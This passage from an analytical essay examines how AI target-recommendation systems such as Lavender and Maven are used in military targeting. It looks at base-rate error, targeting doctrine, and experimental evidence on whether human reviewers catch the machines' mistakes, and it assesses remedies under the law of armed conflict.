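In the invented targeting cell, where ten of 100 nominations are wrong, an average nomination has a 90% chance of being correct. The five-minute check removes six errors, and if it rejects no lawful targets, 90 of the 94 approved nominations are correct, or about 96%. Adding a search for a second source would raise this to about 98%.

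These figures are averages, and an individual file can be much more doubtful. A reviewer who learns of the phone repairman's trade, for example, cannot approve him on the grounds that 96% of approved nominations are correct.

The figure also covers only whether the person is a fighter. If there is a 96% chance that he is and, independently, a 90% chance that he is the man in the house, the chance that the missile will hit a fighter is about 86%. Live video of him entering the house would raise that chance, while relying on a report several days old might lower it considerably.

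### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong about most people it flags

The invented cell starts with a list that is 90% correct. A system that screens a whole population may produce a much worse list, even if it classifies most people correctly.

Suppose 2% of a city's residents are fighters, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians. Among 10,000 residents, it flags 180 of the 200 fighters and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 civilians. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged people, or 15.5%, are fighters.

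The next table adds the cell's two checks, on the assumption that the first again catches 60% of errors, the second catches half of the remainder, and neither rejects any fighters.

| Stage | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Left after the five-minute check | 180 | 392 | 31% |
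| Left after the search for a second source | 180 | 196 | 48% |

Even after both checks, a person on the list is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. The classifier is informative, since someone it flags is nearly eight times as likely to be a fighter as an average resident. But civilians outnumber fighters 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians adds more names than correctly flagging most of the fighters.

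In a camp where half the people are fighters, 90% of those flagged by the same classifier would be fighters. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians will get the same 90%. A commander who then uses it across the city may think that nine in ten flagged people are fighters, when fewer than one in six are. For 90% of the flagged people in the city to be fighters, the classifier would have to find the same 180 fighters while wrongly flagging only 20 civilians, or about one in 490 civilians instead of one in ten.

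### Which thresholds these figures meet

The table compares three of the figures with the stated standards. All entries except those for Norway are judgements, because the other standards contain no number.

| Standard | 15.5%: flagged in the city | 90%: the cell before its check | 96%: the cell after its check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information | Seek more information | Seek more information if possible |
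| United Kingdom | Fails | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Norway | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| France and Spain | Fails | Debatable | Probably passes |
| United States | Fails if the reviewer knows the figure | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Supreme Court of Israel | Fails | Doubtful, as nobody has verified the information | Depends on how thorough the check was |

Article 57 requires the five-minute check because it is feasible, even if the reviewer is already 90% certain and so meets Norway's threshold. The American entry for 15.5% depends on what the reviewer knows, because one who has only heard that the system is "90% accurate" might approve its recommendations in good faith. The commander who supplied that figure without finding out how many of the flagged people were civilians would have a weaker defence.

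Vestner expects AI to lead to numerical thresholds for doubt, as well as for feasibility. He gives 80% certainty as an example and argues that the threshold can never be below 50%, because there would then be more uncertainty than certainty. He accepts that it may vary with the situation, the target and the possible collateral damage.

Lawyers have mostly avoided such numbers. The *Tallinn Manual* calls the required level of doubt "unsettled". The manual on air and missile warfare instead sets the threshold at doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. Lawyers are cautious partly because circumstances vary so much, and partly because a percentage can look more exact than it is. If 1% of the city's residents were fighters instead of 2%, the share of fighters among those flagged would fall from 15.5% to about 8%, and in a war nobody may know whether 1% or 2% is right.

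A published number would also reveal how many mistakes a government is prepared to accept. If every target had exactly a 90% chance of being lawful, a force that attacked 1,000 of them should expect about 100 to be unlawful. A government can avoid stating that figure by using a phrase such as "reasonable certainty", but this does not reduce the number of mistakes.

A force that uses scores needs a numerical threshold. If its lawyers do not discuss where to set it, an engineer unfamiliar with Article 50 may end up deciding. The force could set a minimum probability for each type of target, well above 50% for a home, and require reviewers to refuse anything below it. Reviewers would also have to refuse a target above the minimum if they found a specific reason for doubt in the file and could not resolve it.

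## How targeting cells review machine recommendations

In most headquarters, several groups of people examine a proposed target before anyone attacks it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out the procedure for the alliance, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) issued a similar one for American forces. The steps are the same whether an analyst or a program first identified the target, so following an AI nomination through them shows where someone might catch a mistake. Actual practice is much harder to establish, because most of the public evidence consists of anonymous officers' accounts, official praise and a few totals.

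### A planned target's route to approval

Suppose image-recognition software detects lorries unloading crates at a warehouse and labels the building a probable ammunition store. NATO calls this target discovery. The table's first two columns follow the warehouse through the rest of NATO's procedure, and the third gives an example of a mistake each step could reveal.

| Step | What staff do | Mistake they could catch |
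|---|---|---|
| Basic development | Record what the building is, where it is, what it does and why it matters | The software gave the wrong address |
| Intermediate development | Work out how its loss would affect the enemy | Nobody can explain what military purpose it serves |
| Quality control | Test the accuracy of the intelligence in the file | Everything rests on one old image |
| Validation | Decide whether the target fits the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and the law | The evidence shows crates but not ammunition |
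| Capabilities analysis | Choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians | There is a school next door |
| Commander's decision | Rank the targets and approve the list that orders units to attack | The military gain does not justify the expected harm |
| Positive identification | Match the building to the file before attacking | The building no longer looks or functions as the file describes |

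NATO expects staff to develop an obvious military objective very quickly, and to take more time and use more surveillance when a target is complex or close to civilian buildings. A board then validates the target. The task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff.

Quality control matters most for an AI nomination. Intelligence staff at least one level above the task force coordinate quality control, which brings in people who did not build the file. But they can check only what the file contains. If an analyst has entered the software's label as the building's function without including the images behind it, the reviewers will see a complete form and may not realise that no person has judged what the building is for.

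The validation board must also consider how accurate and credible the sources are. If software is one of the sources, the board has good reason to ask how often the software's labels are wrong. The legal adviser can ask too, since NATO wants advisers involved from discovery to engagement and expects them to request specific intelligence. The commander remains responsible for the decision, and staff must formally record both the decision and their advice.

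NATO's definition of "feasible" omits the weapons protocols' reference to humanitarian and military considerations and adds "using all the information reasonably available". Under NATO doctrine, attackers are answerable for facts they "should reasonably have obtained" as well as those they had. A cell that never opened the records behind a recommendation could not use ignorance of their contents as an excuse.

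The American procedure includes a further check called vetting, in which intelligence agencies outside the command help establish what a target is used for and point out reasons for caution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise commanders to reserve it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The commander can still attack if an agency has doubts. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it depends on somebody recognising that a target is risky before sending it to them. If software labels a clinic as a barracks with high confidence, staff may see no reason to have it vetted.

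A 230-page American manual gives more detailed standards for target development. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's bolded warning that a lack of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. Commanders therefore have a military reason, as well as a legal one, to take the checks seriously.

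### Targets that appear during operations

A lorry that software spots on live drone video may be gone before a board can meet. For such dynamic targets, American forces use a shorter sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds a step for exploiting the results of the attack.

Operators first find the lorry and decide whether it deserves more attention. To fix it, they point sensors at it to identify and locate it precisely, and they estimate how long they have. They track it from then on, and if they lose sight of it they will probably have to identify it again. In the "target" step, staff validate the lorry, check the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval before a unit attacks.

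For unplanned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same diligence and rigour as for planned ones but accept less detail. Staff may treat a target as fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. That fits how Article 57 treats a shortage of time.

The shorter sequence includes fewer separate reviews of the evidence. Different groups prepare, test and validate the file on the warehouse, but one small cell may do all of this for the lorry within minutes, while also choosing the weapon and clearing the airspace. By then it may have diverted a drone and an aircraft from other work, which gives it a reason to hope that the lorry is a real target. If a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs expect a "much abbreviated" approval process.

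Both doctrines try to make up for the lack of time through preparation. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent kind, NATO wants a table agreed in advance that lists the types of target, who may approve an attack and how much civilian harm the commander may authorise. Staff also need quick access to a legal adviser. A headquarters could add a column for the evidence it requires when only software has identified the target, so that officers settle that question before a target appears.

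Soldiers in close combat do not have to follow NATO's procedure, which also does not limit self-defence.

### The Barisha strike

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case in which software found a target during an operation. The investigation appeared on the website of Airwars, which records civilian casualties. Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone video and other surveillance.

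In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker called Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven's software detected their vehicle, which personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

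The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The software had correctly detected a vehicle, which completed the "find" step, but the commander still needed to know who was inside and whether they threatened the raid. The published account does not establish what staff did to find out. The commander may have feared an attack on the special forces and had very little time. But if the men were farm workers, as Barakat told NPR, better vehicle detection would not have saved them.

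### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, is the most detailed public account of officers reviewing a machine's list of people. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for it. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the total changed with the army's threshold for marking someone. Officers had general permission to adopt the list, and did not have to find out why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence.

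A system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when people on Lavender's list came home, and another, Habsora, proposed buildings as targets, according to The Conversation.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Another, whom the magazine called B., remembered "just a few seconds", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams. B. said that staff had at first checked for machine errors. In NATO's terms, the score had replaced most of target development, and checking that the person was male had replaced quality control.

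The army had measured Lavender's accuracy before relying on it heavily. According to +972 Magazine, staff examined a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) called the 10% error rate arguably more disturbing than the 20-second reviews.

Wolf puts sampling first among the checks, and the army deserves credit if it did it. An error rate of 10% in a sample of 300 would suggest a true rate of roughly 7% to 14%. But that estimate applies only to the threshold in use at the time. The sampling also measured only whether people belonged to Hamas, so it could not show whether they would be at home when the bomb fell.

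If one in ten of the 37,000 names on the list was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 errors. The next table shows how long ten officers working ten hours a day would have needed to review every name.

| Time spent on each name | Total reviewing time | Time for ten officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 days |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 31 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 370 days |

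If 100 officers had spent five minutes on each of the 37,000 people on the list, the check would have taken about three days. At an hour per person, it would have taken 37 days. The number of officers who did this work is not public. The army also only had to check the people it intended to attack, not everyone on the list.

The reviewers may also have had time for longer reviews. One officer told *The Guardian*, with which +972 Magazine had shared its material, about spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. At that rate, 60 reviews take 20 minutes. The officer may have had other work, but the short reviews alone do not show that the cell lacked time for longer ones.

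The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the army had confirmed using AI to guide its tactics but insisted that the output was advisory and that humans made the key decisions.

The two accounts are partly compatible. In both, a person approves each target, and an army can require independent examination while some of its officers ignore the rule. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops attacked without any. This supports the claim that the army relaxed its checks, though it suggests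 that its rules still required more of them than +972 Magazine's sources described. Records of how many names officers rejected, and why, would be better evidence than either side's recollections.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests, and the software company Palantir took on a larger role. Palantir's Maven Smart System now brings together information from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one screen.

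Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the system in a video that KTVZ describes. The software identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

The United States acknowledged in February 2024 that it had used AI to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*. By March 2026, every regional American command was using Maven, according to a Pentagon memo reported in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo called for making Maven a programme of record, which would give it stable funding.

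The best-known staffing figures come from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could roughly match the output of the targeting cell of about 2,000 people for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target.

If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the staff time for each target falls by 99%. At 1,000 decisions an hour, each of the 20 would have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else. But the 1,000 was a goal, and some decisions to dismiss a target take only a moment. Part of the saving also comes from no longer copying data between systems, which did not protect civilians. Determining whether Maven reduces scrutiny would require comparing the time staff spent on verification before and after they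 adopted it, and the exercise figures do not separate verification from other work.

### Targets and hours in the Iran campaign

American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, the sixth day of their 2026 campaign against Iran, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Central Command, which ran the campaign, said its forces were using AI tools to manage large amounts of data. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

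On the first day, American forces hit an average of 42 targets an hour, or one every 86 seconds. Reports put the total after four days at nearly 2,000, so the rate fell to about 330 a day over the next three days, or roughly one every four minutes.

Many people can review targets at once, and they can start long before a war, so we can't conclude that someone had 86 seconds to review each target. According to NATO's doctrine, targeting needs considerable preparation, and American regional commands keep databases of targets for their contingency plans. Much of the first day's list probably came from those databases. The drop after the first day is consistent with this, though damaged air defences or a lack of aircraft could also explain it.

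The time available for each target also depends on the number of reviewers. If 20 people had reviewed all 1,000 targets during one twelve-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. With 200 people, they would have had more than two hours. Central Command has not published staff figures that would allow this calculation, or the number of targets that software proposed first.

The reported total of about 13,500 strikes for the whole campaign is even less useful for estimating review time, because a large base is one target but may be struck dozens of times after a single review. None of these figures can establish how carefully anyone checked a particular target, such as the school in Minab that was hit during the campaign.

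Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to American targeting. That may well be true, and outsiders could test it if the Pentagon published how many AI nominations reviewers rejected and how many approved targets later proved to be wrong. A very low rejection rate would be reassuring only if few of the approved targets proved to be wrong.

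### Changes to doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine its targeting cells follow, giving AI a larger part in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which draws on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. The 2018 edition is still the latest public one.

*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets the change as a move from approving each attack in advance to supervising AI recommendations with a power of veto. This is a second-hand reading of an unpublished text and may be wrong. If it is right, an attack would go ahead when the reviewer runs out of time, whereas a target that needed approval would have stayed off the list.

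Allied forces have similar gaps in their guidance. NATO issued its targeting doctrine in 2021, four years before it bought its own version of Maven. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

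Supporters of military AI often say it protects civilians by making targeting more accurate. Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

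In the two years after Maven arrived, American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Dividing one by the other shows how much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. With totals this small, one or two disastrous attacks could have raised the toll per strike by that much.

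The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia during this period. Looser rules can lead to more strikes and to more deaths in each one, so they could explain the whole increase even if Maven had no effect. Maven might have prevented some deaths that the new rules would otherwise have caused, or it might have helped staff find more targets than they could properly check. The figures are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, although the title of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests that the software was to blame.

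Shabibi concludes, more carefully, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion and weaken the claim that Somalia proves AI made strikes safer. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon could make that comparison, but it still classifies which strikes Maven assisted.

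## Testing whether a human reviewer catches the machine's errors

In every targeting procedure described so far, a person can reject the software's recommendation. This protects civilians only if that person rejects wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2021, warned that people, including experts, are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. A commander who relies on reviewers therefore needs to know how many of the software's mistakes they catch.

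### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the machine's false positives that the reviewer catches. In the invented targeting cell, the five-minute check has so far had a detection rate of 60%. If the rate were really 10%, the reviewers would still spend 500 minutes on 100 nominations, but they would catch one of the ten wrong targets instead of six. Each wrong target they removed would take 500 minutes of work instead of about 83.

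The lower rate also changes which check the cell should make first. If a search for a second source catches half of all errors, it removes five wrong targets in 1,500 minutes, or one every 300 minutes, which is a better use of time than the five-minute check. A cell that wrongly believed its reviewers caught 60% of errors would make the five-minute check first.

The cell needs the reviewer's false-alarm rate (the share of correct recommendations they reject) as well as their detection rate, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every target. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell flawed recommendations from sound ones) from their criterion (how much evidence of a problem they need before rejecting). A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more lawful targets, without getting better at telling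 them apart.

| Review of 100 nominations, ten of them wrong | Wrong targets removed | Lawful targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Rejecting one in ten at random | 1 | 9 | 90.0% |
| 10% detection, 5% false alarms | 1 | 4.5 | 90.5% |
| 60% detection, 5% false alarms | 6 | 4.5 | 95.5% |

A reviewer with a 10% detection rate hardly improves the list, even though the records would show that a person had examined every target.

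### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-known reason reviewers miss a machine's errors is automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to the machine. In a study of software that supports medical decisions, Kücking (2024) found that non-specialists were the most susceptible. The bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software gave no alert. An officer might approve a civilian as a target because of a high score, or not look for a clinic because the screen showed no warning.

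Hasty approval can have causes other than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that a force's procedures may tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. If officers had general permission to adopt Lavender's list, as +972 Magazine reported, training them to resist automation bias would not have fixed the instructions.

Reviewers may also become less alert when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the invented cell's software is wrong once in 100 nominations, each of the four reviewers, handling 25 files a day, sees a wrong one about every four days. Even if their detection rate then falls from 60% to 10%, only 0.9 wrong targets a day get through instead of four, so civilians are still safer with the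 better software. But the reviewers contribute much less to that result than their commander may think.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a search for cues. People can miss them if the interface is poor or they have too little time. Opaque software that displays only a score may show no cues.

Relying on the same data as the software can mislead even a careful reviewer. If the software merged the phone repairman's records with a fighter's and the reviewer sees only the merged file, everything in it may look consistent.

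Fatigue is harder to assess from the military experiments. West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete one survey, and an Australian session lasted about 20 minutes, so neither can show how well an officer reviews files in the ninth hour of a shift.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes experiments with a close replica of a military targeting system, which involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts than when it came from software, especially when many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation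 bias.

This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers automatically defer to AI, but willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to spot a wrong target. Officers who distrust software may reject more of its mistakes and also more of its correct recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias more directly. In May 2025, they showed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022.

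On easier trials where the AI was wrong, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. The study's figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also include trials where the AI was right.

Cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the machine's errors, because the 8.3% leaves out cadets who misidentified an aircraft and then received the same wrong answer from the AI. These cadets missed the error but had no reason to switch. Even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified only 77% of aircraft correctly.

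The same problem affects the finding that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials. This figure appears to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because they already agreed with the AI, so it is weak evidence that they distrusted the AI.

In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had officer cadets watch short films and decide whether to shoot someone approaching their colleagues. Some films had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage and another 27 saw blurred footage. The labels made no statistically significant difference.

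With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one blurred scenario with an armed man in uniform, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 90% with a correct label, 87% with a wrong one and 70% with none. The cadets also made serious mistakes of their own. Even in clear footage of a man in military clothing holding an unusually shaped camera instead of a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was only 32% when the label was wrong.

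### Experiments in which people followed bad advice

Civilians in another simulation deferred much more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people from a university sample and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

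The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Across all disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to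 45.5%.

In another medical study, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,338 decisions about wound images from 223 physicians and nurses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice lowered these clinicians' accuracy significantly below baseline. It adds that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check.

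That may explain part of the difference between the experiments. On the easier trials, the West Point cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants could rely only on memory. But the radiologists had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions, so access to the evidence does not help much if the evidence is hard to interpret. An officer watching live video of a rocket launcher is in a similar position to the cadets, while one with a score and a list of phone contacts may be closer to Holbrook's participants.

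### How well students and volunteers represent a targeting cell

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier version of their 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the military personnel who would do such work. The later West Point results count against that assumption, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched public sample.

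Professional experience seems to help in medicine as well. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants but by 9.6 points among students. Experiments with students and online volunteers may therefore overstate how much trained analysts would defer to AI.

These studies also leave out pressures that could make analysts perform worse. Online volunteers do not have a commander waiting for targets or a backlog of several hundred files, and nobody dies if they make a mistake. Cadets are closer to future officers but have not spent years in a targeting cell. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military procedures.

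These experiments support the conclusion that the detection rate can be very low, even among professionals, and that it depends heavily on the task. They cannot establish the rate for a particular headquarters.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

One remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which this made trainee teachers less likely to follow bad advice. But most of Holbrook's participants still gave way after answering first. An initial judgment is probably more useful when the reviewer has enough evidence to defend it.

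Reviewers in a targeting cell know that the software flagged every file they see, so hiding the score would not be enough. The cell could mix in files on people the software did not flag, so that reviewers have to judge each case. It should also record their first judgment, the software's answer and their final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for doctors. The cell could then see how often the software's answer led reviewers to change a correct judgment to a wrong one.

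Unlike this approach, an independent source can reveal errors that are invisible in the original file. If the cell's reviewers catch one wrong target in ten, a second source that catches half of the remaining nine would raise the average total to 5.5 in ten. Evidence from machine checkers also supports combining checks that make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, but all the systems together found 93.

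Planted errors can also test human reviewers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right. A cell should therefore count an error as caught only if the reviewer rejects the target.

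Suppose the invented cell plants five false nominations a day, which take 25 minutes to review. After four days, reviewers with a 60% detection rate should have caught about 12 of the 20, and reviewers with a 10% rate about two. That difference is enough to tell a useful check from a nearly useless one. The nominations should describe invented people and places, and the system must keep them off any strike list whatever the reviewer decides. Some should imitate real past mistakes, because obvious fakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. These tests would measure vigilance, but they might not improve it.

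The evidence for training is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging, but the study cannot prove that training caused them. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A short course might therefore make some officers too trusting, although the survey did not test courses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends practising with deliberately wrong advice, which would at least give reviewers experience of rejecting it. A simpler measure is to warn people about errors, which *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found helpful in experiments with an invented medical task.

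Displaying uncertainty can help if people know how to use it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. This would improve decisions if the description were accurate. Overall, though, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that the benefits of training and confidence scores seem inconsistent.

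Explanations carry a similar risk. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference in approval between AI and human recommendations. This helps if the AI is right, but it could also make officers more willing to approve its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases should help if they use the extra time to examine the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having AI reviewers check drafts that contained a wrong figure. They caught none of the errors when they could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but the result suggests measuring how many underlying records reviewers open as well as how long they spend.

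On this evidence, a headquarters should start with an independent source for its riskiest targets and use planted nominations to find out whether its other remedies work. Asking for a first judgment is easy enough to try at once. Training, confidence scores and explanations need testing before anyone relies on them.

### Whether a force must measure its reviewers

Wolf's reasoning comes close to requiring such a test. In his account, whether a method distinguishes sufficiently between civilians and lawful targets depends on both how often the software produces false positives and how often operators detect them. A commander who knows only the first rate cannot complete the assessment. Natali Gbele argues similarly in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that having a human decision-maker does not by itself satisfy the duty to verify if opaque or poorly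 validated software shapes the decision-maker's information.

Existing rules do not expressly require forces to test human reviewers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, that calls for training to reduce automation bias, but it is not a treaty. They also quote a 2025 text from the UN expert group that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias, but that text concerns autonomous weapons.

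An obligation to test reviewers would therefore have to follow from the words "everything feasible". In the invented cell, reviewing five planted nominations a day takes about 1% of the reviewers' time and could reveal that a check the commander relies on catches almost no errors. Under Wolf's test, that benefit clearly outweighs the time spent.

As with the choice of features and the daily volume, a commander who relies on these reviewers for tomorrow's attacks is already planning those attacks, so the commander should find out whether the review works if that is feasible. This is why Article 57, which is about verifying particular targets, can also apply to testing staff, which one could otherwise see as general management.

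The argument is weaker for a small unit that receives one recommendation a week, or for a headquarters in the first days of an unexpected war. Either may lack the time to collect meaningful figures. But a force that plans to use such software can test reviewers in exercises beforehand. If reviewers catch 10% of the errors in those tests, the commander has to change the process or find another check, because the human review can no longer justify much confidence in the target.

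### When a machine check protects civilians better

Sari argues that a feasible human check is required if it makes verification more reliable. The same reasoning can justify requiring a machine check. Suppose the cell receives 1,000 nominations a day, 100 of them wrong, and its four reviewers have time to review only 480 for five minutes each. If they detect 10% of the errors in the nominations they review, they would catch about five of the 100 wrong nominations.

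Suppose a second program compares all 1,000 nominations with separate records. It flags 70 of the 100 wrong targets and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 lawful ones. The reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each of the 160 flagged files. If they rejected all of them, they would remove 70 wrong targets instead of five, but also 90 lawful ones. Careful examination could recover many of the lawful targets. If the force can use the program without serious military disadvantage, it has a strong reason to do so.

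However, nobody would have examined the other 840 nominations, 30 of which would be wrong. Whether a force may attack such targets depends partly on whether the law requires human verification, which is disputed. A force that accepts the ICRC's view would have to hold them back until a person could assess them. Otherwise, the better machine check would satisfy the duty more fully than the weak human one, unless a feasible combination of the two would do better.

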